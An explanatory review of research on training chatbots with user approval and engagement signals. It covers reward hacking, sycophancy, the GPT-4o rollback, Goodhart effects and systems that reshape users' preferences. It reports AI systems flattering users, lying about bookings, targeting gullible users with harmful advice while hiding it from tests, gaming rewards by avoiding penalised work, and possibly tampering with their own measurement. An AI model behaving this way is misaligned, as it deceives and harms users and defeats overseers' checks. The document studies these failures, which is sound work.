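Nie and colleagues describe character chatbots that run on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the team tried predicting hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, written feedback, and whether the user would write again within ten minutes. They decided that these predictions were too easy to exploit to be used directly as a reward. Thumbs-up reactions, like hearts, tended to come at the end of a conversation, among thanks and good wishes. Users also tended to approve the final answer but not a clarifying question, so the model favoured wordy answers over asking.

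The failure of the twelfth version contributed to that decision. A reward model scored that version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' prompts, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but active users engaged 2.9% less. Annotators' choices remained the main reward, and predictions of users' behaviour only helped to select example replies for training. This again gave paid annotators more influence than users, but they were asked to choose the more engaging reply and Meta judged the result by usage, so the change did not make endorsement the goal.

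Jin and colleagues, also at Meta, train a chatbot on what users write instead of on their reactions. In a million logged ChatGPT conversations, 26.5% of users' messages were second attempts that included some feedback, and only 1.25% were praise. Unlike a missing heart, a request for more statistics shows what an answer lacked. In their method, a language model uses the complaint to rewrite the disappointing reply, and the chatbot is then trained to prefer the rewrite. This improved personalisation and instruction-following in tests, though the researchers trained the chatbot on old logs and not on live users.

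Coding tools have a signal that depends less on mood, because programmers keep or discard code based on whether it works. Cursor trained its Tab model, which suggests code as people type, on whether they accepted its suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, which implies that people accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions.

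Cursor later applied live training to Composer, an agent that edits code, and released new versions as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in tests, 2.28% more of its edits stayed in users' code and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. But Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. It ended up asking too many questions, unlike Meta's chatbot, which had learned to ask too few. Cursor's engineers noticed the problem because the rate of edits was falling sharply, and they changed the reward.

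## Training on approval, and the flattery it produces

People often approve of answers that agree with them, so a chatbot trained on their approval can earn reward by sycophantically telling them they are right when they are wrong. But people also like correct answers, so it isn't obvious that training on approval would make a chatbot agree with false claims more often.

### When training increases agreement

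In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out mathematically when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes sycophancy more common. RLHF usually means training a chatbot against a reward model that has learned from people's comparisons of answers. Sycophancy increases if sycophantic answers are over-represented among the high-scoring answers that the starting model already gives.

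To put this in symbols, let r(y) be the reward for an answer y, and let β be the strength of the training. Ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βr(y)), then divides by a constant, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Now take a question in which the user states a false belief. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) among the agreeing answers, and m₀ the average among the correcting ones. Training changes the share of agreeing answers by

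p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Z is always positive, so agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, so training has little agreement to amplify.

Suppose someone asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and adds that she thinks it is. Out of 100 answers from the starting model, 70 correct her, and each of these scores 1. Another 27 agree flatly and score 0. The last three agree warmly and praise her curiosity, and the reward model gives them 3. (All these numbers are invented.)

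| Strength of training (β) | m₁ (agreeing answers) | m₀ (correcting answers) | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 1.65 | 26% |
| 1 | 2.91 | 2.72 | 31% |
| 2 | 41.2 | 7.4 | 71% |

On average, this reward model gives corrections a score of 1 and agreeing answers 0.3, and light training makes the chatbot more honest. Stronger training gives increasing weight to the highest scores. At β = 2, the three gushing answers make up 69% of the total, up from 3%. A developer who checked only average rewards, or only a lightly trained version, would have found nothing wrong.

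Shapira and colleagues then looked for this tilt in public reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On most questions the correcting answers scored higher, which is a point in favour of human feedback. The researchers also imitated the effect of training by having a chatbot write several answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the others. The 30% to 40% figure is based on answers generated for the test, so it isn't an estimate of how often a working chatbot will flatter someone.

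### Where the preference for agreement comes from

A reward model picks up its tilt from the comparisons people make, and only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create it. Shapira and colleagues summarise these with

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

where P is the chance that raters prefer the agreeing answer in a given pair. If the reward model's formula fits the raters' choices, its average reward favours agreement exactly when B is above zero. Raters can prefer agreement in most pairs without this happening. If they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, B is about −0.28 and the reward favours correction. A few emphatic rejections of bad flattery can outweigh many mild preferences for it.

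Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person asking the question also judges the answers, because someone who holds a false belief may mistake a correction for an error. They haven't tested this, but it is a serious problem for the view that users are better judges than paid annotators. Users know best what they wanted from a conversation, but they have trouble noticing their own false beliefs.

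Work by researchers at Meta gives the idea some indirect support. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded each answer in three public datasets of human comparisons by how far it agreed with the user. They then took the share of pairs in which people preferred the answer that agreed more and subtracted the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

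| Dataset | Who chose | Margin, all claims | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where agreement was appropriate. That counts against the simple explanation that people teach chatbots to flatter them. But voters on Chatbot Arena, who judge answers to their own questions, clearly preferred answers that supported moral claims that should have been challenged. Their votes resemble user feedback more closely than the Community Alignment data does. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

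Replacing human judges with an AI can still reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong about the facts. The researchers trained a small chatbot on each set of instructions. On average, these chatbots wrongly agreed with 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for chatbots trained on instructions favouring the opposite values. The gap is small, and the researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to produce it. When values were picked at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it.

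### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' approval more weight in training ChatGPT, then withdrew the updated GPT-4o model within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter account earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Both explanations fit the theory,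 but they are the company's early assessments. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI reports no experiment that separates their effects.

The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on their word alone, and chose to launch it because users had responded well.

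Those A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These reflect much the same kind of approval that the training had just started to reward, so the tests were unlikely to show that approval was a bad guide. The testers' doubts came instead from their own sense of how the model ought to behave.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about a day. It withdrew the whole update, including the changes unrelated to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

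### Chatbots that behave differently with different users

The April update reached all of ChatGPT's users at once, so its flattery was easy to notice. A chatbot that misbehaved only with people who rewarded it would be much harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* showed in 2024 that training can produce such a chatbot. The researchers used simulated users and models that were small for the time. In each round, a chatbot held thousands of conversations, and another model rated each one out of ten from the user's point of view. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the highest-rated and lowest-rated sixteenths, as if users had given those conversations a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

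| Setting | What the chatbot did after training |
|---|---|
| Therapy for problems such as anger or drug use | Encouraged drug use, violence and theft |
| Booking tickets with a tool that always failed | Reported successful bookings, or talked users out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | Made users more likely to try it |
| Political questions from users of different leanings | Worked out each user's opinion and agreed with it, even on harmful views |

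At first, every simulated user could be won over in this way. The researchers then described some users as gullible and the rest as independent-minded. The chatbot learned to pick out the gullible users and harm them while behaving normally with almost everyone else. Gullible users fared about as badly when they made up 2% of users as when they were more numerous. The researchers think the number of such users in the training data matters more than their share. At the time of the GPT-4o update, 2% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users was ten million people.

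Several obvious remedies failed. Adding standard training data on harmlessness rarely helped, even when it made up most of the mix. The researchers also tried five versions of a filter that used another model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. Some reduced the harm, but none solved the problem. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations. But mildly harmful replies still got through and earned higher ratings than harmless ones, and the chatbot progressed from those to extreme advice. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot began persuading users that they didn't want to travel.

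Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the change. In the setting about first-time risks, the sycophancy score even fell as the chatbot's advice got worse. Asking the chatbots to write out their reasoning also revealed little, because they usually argued that the harmful advice was in the user's interest.

All of this depends on simulated users whom the researchers designed to reward bad advice. The experiment shows what training will do if the data contain such users, but not how many real users resemble them or how often those real users leave ratings.

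A chatbot can also treat users differently without further training, because many assistants now receive a summary of the user along with each question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite wrongful agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user just before the message raised wrongful agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message, so how an assistant stores and retrieves information about a user may affect how much it flatters them.

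The users' manner mattered more than their profiles. Without any profile, the models wrongly agreed with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. The users were synthetic and the messages were meant to be difficult, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use. But average rates for individual models ranged from 0.2% to 47.9% on the same messages, which suggests that developers have a good deal of control over the problem.

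### Warmth alone can raise errors

Training can make a model more sycophantic even when it doesn't use anyone's approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models to write this way and tested them on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

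| What the researchers added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.24 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the 7.43-point average for ordinary questions in its main analysis. An effect of 7.43 points is still large, because the original models answered between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task.

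The researchers checked several other explanations. Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold, direct style stayed about as accurate as before or improved, so retraining alone did not cause the loss of accuracy. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap to 6.99 points. Their scores for mathematics and general knowledge stayed about the same, except that the smallest model got worse at general knowledge, and they refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer who tested only mathematics, general knowledge and refusals would have missed the loss of accuracy.

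Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn the link between warmth and inaccuracy from human conversation, where people often soften or withhold the truth to be kind. If so, a reward for warmth could make a chatbot less accurate even if users never rewarded a false answer. Meta's chatbots, which became more cheerful when trained on heart reactions, may have had this problem too. However, Ibrahim and colleagues used a simple training method, and a company that rewarded warmth and accuracy together might avoid the trade-off.

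### What flattery does to the people who receive it

Flattery can do more harm in advice about quarrels than in answers to trivia questions, because it can affect other people as well. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

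The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the supportive chatbot were 25% more convinced that they were in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been supported.

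People nevertheless rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They trusted the supportive chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. A system trained on ratings or return visits would therefore learn to give the replies that made people less willing to make amends. Participants rated the replies before they could see how the quarrel turned out, so the ratings measure satisfaction but don't show whether people would still endorse the replies once they knew the outcome.

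Neither a friendlier tone nor being told that the advice came from a person affected participants' judgements of the dispute. Training for warmth can lead a chatbot to agree too much, as the study of warm models found, but making it sound colder probably won't protect the user once it agrees.

These experiments compared support with criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral replies as support. Some of the effect may come from criticism making people more contrite. In the real conflicts, no outside panel had decided who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. "Dependence" is also a strong word for what people said about future use after a single conversation.

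Companion apps offer better evidence of systems that hold on to people, though they do it more by pleading than by flattery. De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether real users say goodbye to chatbots. Across three collections of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share passed half in some of the longest conversations. An app can therefore often tell when someone is about to leave, and the most engaged users signal it most clearly. The team's audit then found that companion apps answered goodbyes with emotional appeals. Some replies begged the user to stay, and others offered a secret or a selfie if the user waited a moment longer.

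In the audit, GPT-4o played the user and said goodbye after only four exchanges. The apps made their appeals even to a new user, but the audit didn't cover what they say to people who have used them for months. In a later experiment, needy and coercive appeals made people feel the most manipulated and the most inclined to quit, so a reward based on approval might discourage such appeals.

### Whether users notice or mind

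*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how studies measure sycophancy in chatbots and found none that examined how people perceived it. Many tests give the chatbot a description of the user and count a changed answer as sycophancy, although some of those changes may be ordinary tailoring. Batzner and colleagues recommend a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", unless researchers have measured what users think. Cheng and colleagues have since filled part of this gap and found that people liked the behaviour.

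When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many people protested that they had lost a warmer companion, and within days the company brought the old model back for paying subscribers. The protesters were not asking for the April update, which OpenAI had rolled back in less than a week, and a person can miss a model's warmth without wanting it to endorse mistakes. But critics had continued to call GPT-4o sycophantic after the rollback, so some users valued behavior that critics considered a fault.

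*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) found the same division in Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. Some users were irritated by praise at the start of every answer. Others tested the chatbot, for example by proposing a weak business plan to see whether it would object. People dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often wanted affirmation and said that it helped them. But one user with health anxiety said the chatbot fed the anxiety by supplying frightening statistics on request.

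Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing sycophancy altogether may be a mistake, but their evidence shows only that some people in distress find affirmation comforting. It doesn't show that these people were better off later, or that they needed agreement with false beliefs to feel supported. Reddit users are also an unusual sample, because people who post about flattery have already noticed it, whereas participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the chatbot that took their side as objective, fair or honest.

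## Diagnosing why the signal and the person's judgement part

A system's measured reward can rise without people thinking any better of it, for at least four possible reasons. The estimate of their feeling may contain errors that selection magnifies. It may accurately record behaviour they don't endorse. It may capture how they feel this evening but not how they will feel next month. Or using the system may have changed how people judge things. A better detector would reduce the errors but do little about the other three.

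### Selection favours the estimator's mistakes

Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised this wording of a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy. A simple model shows when the law holds and how much damage it does.

Suppose a chatbot drafts several replies, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Each score S is the sum of V, the value the user would endorse, and an error X:

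S = V + X

Let V and X be independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of four replies then has an average score of 1.46 but an average value of only 0.73. With 100 replies, the figures are 3.55 and 1.77. Value and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of a high score on average. In general, the share that is value is

Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

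If the errors had twice the standard deviation, only a fifth of the score would be value.

The developer in this example overestimates the improvement by a factor of two, but is still right to keep optimising. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this the benign case. Among the highest-scoring replies, the score is almost useless for telling which reply is better, but the average value of the replies keeps rising.

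Now suppose one reply in a hundred has a freak error in its score. These errors raise scores so much that any reply with one beats every reply without one, and they vary so much in size that the reply with the largest error wins regardless of its value. Whenever a batch contains such an error, the winner is on average no better than a random reply.

| Replies to choose from | Average score without freak errors | Average value without freak errors | Average value with freak errors |
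|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.65 |
| 500 | 4.29 | 2.15 | 0.01 |

A developer who tested selection on batches of only 4 or 20 replies would see it work. Almost every batch of 500 contains a freak error, so selection at that size adds almost no value.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme one shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose such errors are independent of value, and extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme values. If a developer keeps only the options that score at least t, then as t rises

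E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V]

The remaining options are no better than the ones the developer started with, because a huge score is much more likely to come from a rare, large error than from exceptional quality. But value keeps rising if it has no upper limit and the errors are independent, with light tails like those of a normal distribution.

Developers often try to contain reward hacking by penalising departures from the original model, as Meta did when it trained on hearts. This penalty can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. A chatbot that behaves normally 99% of the time and produces a reply scoring 1,000 the other 1% raises its average score by about 10 while staying very close to the original model. Kwa and colleagues show that such policies can reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small penalty, though they don't claim that ordinary training would find them. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic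 Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different penalty, based on Rényi divergence, which counts rare but drastic departures more heavily and so limits how far they can inflate the reward.

### Errors that depend on what is being judged

Reward models can fail without heavy tails. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained others to imitate it. Optimising against the imitations eventually lowered the original model's score. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They suspect that the decline in the 2022 study came from errors that depended on the quality of the answer.

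They give an example of such errors. Value is normally distributed, and the score is exact for very good and very bad options but noisy for middling ones, with values between −1 and 1. Nearly all the extreme scores then belong to middling options with lucky errors. (The paper says the winner's value tends to 0, but under its assumptions the limit is 1. Either way, further selection soon stops helping.)

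The result is worse if the noise is greatest for bad options. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that selection can then do worse than random choice, even with normally distributed errors. In one simulation where selection failed, the scores still ranked options correctly 83% of the time. An emotion detector could have this fault if it were least reliable for unhappy people, some of whom smile out of politeness or frustration. Its highest happiness readings might then come from miserable people.

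*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a rough formula for when selection starts to do harm. It concerns right and wrong answers, but the same arithmetic applies to replies that users would endorse or regret. Suppose endorsed replies score higher on average, by d, but regretted replies have more variable scores, with a standard deviation larger by s. The best regretted reply catches up with the best endorsed one at about

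n = exp(d² / 2s²)

replies. If d is 1 and s is 0.3, that is about 260 replies. If s is 0.5, it is about 7. A modest change in how variable the bad replies are can therefore make a safe amount of selection unsafe.

Such failures seem uncommon in the reward models tested so far. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five tasks with checkable answers. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers were worse than average, and all six involved writing code. This is reassuring for tasks with checkable answers, but there is no answer key for what a user will endorse next month.

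The symptom is a gap between the reward and some measure that training didn't use, and the gap widens as optimisation gets stronger. The remedy is to reduce the errors or select less aggressively. In the example with normal errors, averaging two reward models with independent errors would raise the value of the best of 100 replies from 1.77 to 2.05. But two models trained on the same hearts would probably both score "bye" too highly, so averaging them wouldn't remove the mistake.

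### When people do more than they want to

A perfect record of what someone does can still be a poor guide to what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare an online platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The guest may love chips and want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl.

Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a deliberate self. The user views a series of items, such as short videos. While the deliberate self is interested, each item is worth v on average, but watching it means giving up something else worth W. After each item, the deliberate self stays interested with probability q. The impulsive self wants another item with probability p, which they call "moreishness", and then the user continues without thinking.

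A session therefore has two parts. The deliberate self enjoys 1/(1 − q) items on average and then has had enough. The user still can't leave until the impulsive self also loses interest, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each costing W and giving nothing in return:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The user foresees all this, on average, and doesn't open the app if welfare would be negative. In the following example, v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8.

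| Moreishness (p) | Average items per session | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

As the platform increases the moreishness of its videos, sessions double in length and the user's benefit disappears. A slight further increase makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero welfare.

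They assume that the platform wants its users to be happy. The platform goes wrong because it can measure how long people stay but not what they get out of it. If sessions grew longer, its figures could look the same whether or not the videos had held the deliberate self's interest for longer.

Moreish content can also be good for people. Suppose that each increase in p raises the value of an item by the same amount, so v = 2 + p. Welfare then peaks at 6.5, when p is about 0.55 and a session lasts 6.2 items. Engagement peaks at 14.5 items, where welfare is again zero. Until p reaches about 0.55, a platform that pursued engagement would also increase its users' welfare.

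*Machine Love* (2023) found a similar pattern in a simulation whose agents wandered around a grid trying to meet their needs. As the researchers optimised the grid for engagement, flourishing at first rose too. The optimisation then settled on places that strongly attracted the agents but did little to meet their need for belonging, and flourishing suffered.

Engagement can be misleading even when people have no impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the most engaging content is no more moreish than the best content, it must hold people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. EA's rule for the last level of its puzzle game would have a similar effect, since it makes players take more rounds to get the ending they want.

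Users can resist by refusing tempting content, but this takes foresight. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decide whether to engage but not for how long. If tempting items hold a user for ten minutes and better ones for four, she must turn down more than 60% of the tempting items before an engagement-maximising system would stop offering them. She also loses the enjoyment those items would have given her, so refusing is worthwhile only if she cares enough about later recommendations. A button that let her signal disinterest with a little effort would reduce the foresight required.

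Regret after long sessions is the clearest symptom of this problem, and sudden quitting by heavy users is another. More data on session length won't fix it, so the system needs either evidence from moments when people are choosing deliberately or a design with natural stopping points.

### The case for trusting choices

Economists who rely on revealed preference can object that Kleinberg and colleagues assume the answer in their model by defining welfare as what the deliberate self wants. The deliberate self can be wrong too. Someone who planned to study all evening but played a game with a friend instead may have had the better evening, even if she feels guilty the next day.

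Choices also require people to give something up, such as the hour they spend playing, whereas a survey answer requires no sacrifice and may reflect what the person thinks she ought to say. People can also be wrong about what drives their choices, as the study of writing assistance showed. Kleinberg and colleagues accept much of this case. In their model, longer sessions generally indicate happier users when those users have no impulsive self. They also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. They warn against assuming that all online content is addictive.

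Outsiders who want to overrule people's choices rarely have better information. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a browser plug-in that reorders a feed purely for the user's benefit. Unless it has another source of information, it must also rank posts by engagement. A critic might have called the easier puzzle boards for lapsing players manipulative and demanded their removal, but removing them could have left struggling players stuck to satisfy someone else's view of how they should spend their evening.

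This is a good argument against replacing people's choices with an outsider's taste, but some choices are more informative than others. In the model, the deliberate self decides whether to open the app, so nobody opens it expecting to end up worse off. Coming back after a week away is therefore much better evidence of value than watching a ninth video after midnight. On this reasoning, churn is a better signal than minutes spent, but only if people can predict how a visit will go and how it will affect them later.

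### Relief now, harm later

A system can measure feeling correctly, and serve someone who has no inner conflict, and still do harm if its reward covers too short a period. *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment* (Adorno, Moharir and Kandala, 2026) describes a simulation in which loneliness drifts over time and repeated short-term comfort causes harm that accumulates. The simulation compared software agents trained for engagement with agents trained for long-term well-being. The agents trained for engagement favoured immediate relief and did not improve the underlying loneliness.

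Invented numbers can illustrate the arithmetic. Each evening, a chatbot can either comfort a lonely man or encourage him to ring a friend. Comfort raises his mood by 3 points that evening but lowers it by 0.5 on each of the next ten evenings, perhaps because he makes less effort to see people. Encouragement raises it by 1 point that evening and by 0.3 on each of the next ten.

If the chatbot counts only the current evening, comfort scores higher than encouragement, 3 to 1. If each later evening counts for 70% as much as the one before, comfort still scores higher, 1.9 to 1.7. At 90%, encouragement scores higher, 2.8 to 0.1.

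After ten evenings of comfort, the man starts each conversation 5 points below where he began, and the chatbot lifts him to −2. After ten evenings of encouragement, he would be at +4. A chatbot rewarded for how much he cheers up during a conversation would record a gain of 3 points every night. Its log would not show his decline, which appears only in how he feels when he arrives.

The simulation shows what follows if comfort does cumulative harm, but that harm is an assumption built into it. The short-term relief is real. In research co-authored by the marketing professor Stefano Puntoni and reported by Knowledge at Wharton, talking to empathetic chatbots significantly reduced people's loneliness for a short time.

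Longer trials partly support the worry, but not the assumption of harm. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes randomised trials with 3,534 people, in which researchers adjusted the internal workings of AI models to make them seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Over four weeks, relationship-seeking models became less appealing, but signs of attachment grew and people became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

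They interpret this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern that can lead to dependence. This separation also weakens the argument that returning to an app proves its value, since these people increasingly wanted something they enjoyed less. However, the lack of a discernible benefit doesn't establish harm, and four weeks may be too short to find either.

The remedy is to count later outcomes, which requires someone to follow up with users and work out which of many conversations made the difference. This has partly worked elsewhere. Clickbait gets clicks at first but later makes users distrustful, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) reports that avoiding it was one reason YouTube explored recommendation systems that looked further ahead. But the paper also shows that planning over a longer period gives a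 system more opportunity to change what its users want.

### When the system changes the person

All the models so far treat a person's judgement as fixed. Carroll and colleagues model it as something that can change and that the system can influence. In their framework, a person has a cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, so the same person can score the same action differently at different times.

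In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first exposure and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later exposure +100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen breaks even on the second exposure and reaches +800 by the tenth. It therefore converts him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, even though every reading of his feelings is correct and he is delighted with nearly everything he sees.

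Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible states. If the changed person would give sufficiently higher scores in the long run, a system that looks far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause the change. A system rewarded for inferred happiness would therefore favour whatever makes people easiest to please.

Relying on Bob's original judgement would protect him from the conspiracy theories only if he didn't already believe them when the system learned his preferences. If he did, the system would keep him a conspiracy theorist and pull him back if he began to have doubts. This safeguard would also fail Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

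Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. Five of them show the range of answers to the question of whose judgement should count:

| Whose judgement counts | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system converts him | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | The system converts him, even in one step | Ignores every earlier objection |
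| The person at the start | The system leaves him alone | Prevents people from changing their minds |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system leaves him alone | Gives no credit for helping people to develop better judgement |
| Every person they might become | The system leaves him alone | Often permits nothing but inaction |

The last rule allows an action only if every possible version of the person would think it at least as good as having no system. It is the safest of the five, but it could forbid a tutor from teaching a reluctant student to love mathematics. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with exactly the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome, so we can't tell coaching from propaganda by the numbers alone. If the system had introduced Bob to running, which he hated at first and then loved, many people would call it a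 good coach.

Bob's endorsement isn't a reliable test either. Telling him everything the system did would expose many deceptions, but he might learn exactly how it had converted him and still thank it for opening his eyes. Asking him beforehand has the opposite problem, because he would be judging an experience he hadn't had.

Real systems also seem to change the people whose reactions they measure, though less dramatically. In the trials described in *Neural steering vectors*, people who spent four weeks with relationship-seeking AI came to see it relatively more as a friend than as a tool, and their beliefs about whether AI is conscious also shifted. A rating from the fourth week therefore comes from someone with a different idea of what they are rating. A very capable system might even tamper with the measurement itself.

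Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single objective can settle whose judgement counts. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends, students and patients in acceptable ways without a theory of which version of the person to obey. In practice, a developer would have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and tell users about them, because better measurement can't settle that question.

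One companion chatbot could have all four problems at once, and fixing one may leave the others untouched or make them worse.

| Cause | Model | Symptom | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection favours the estimator's errors | Score = value + error | The reward pulls away from a measure that training didn't use, and the gap grows with stronger optimisation | Reduce the errors or optimise less strongly |
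| Behaviour differs from preference | An impulsive and a deliberate self share control | People regret long sessions, and heavy users suddenly quit | Use evidence from deliberate choices and add stopping points |
| The horizon is too short | Comfort relieves loneliness now and adds to harm later | Each session helps, but people arrive feeling worse | Follow people up and count later outcomes |
| The system changes the person | Reward functions that change and can be influenced | People approve afterwards of what they would have refused beforehand | Decide openly which influence is acceptable |

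## Whether a perfect happiness detector would be a safe objective

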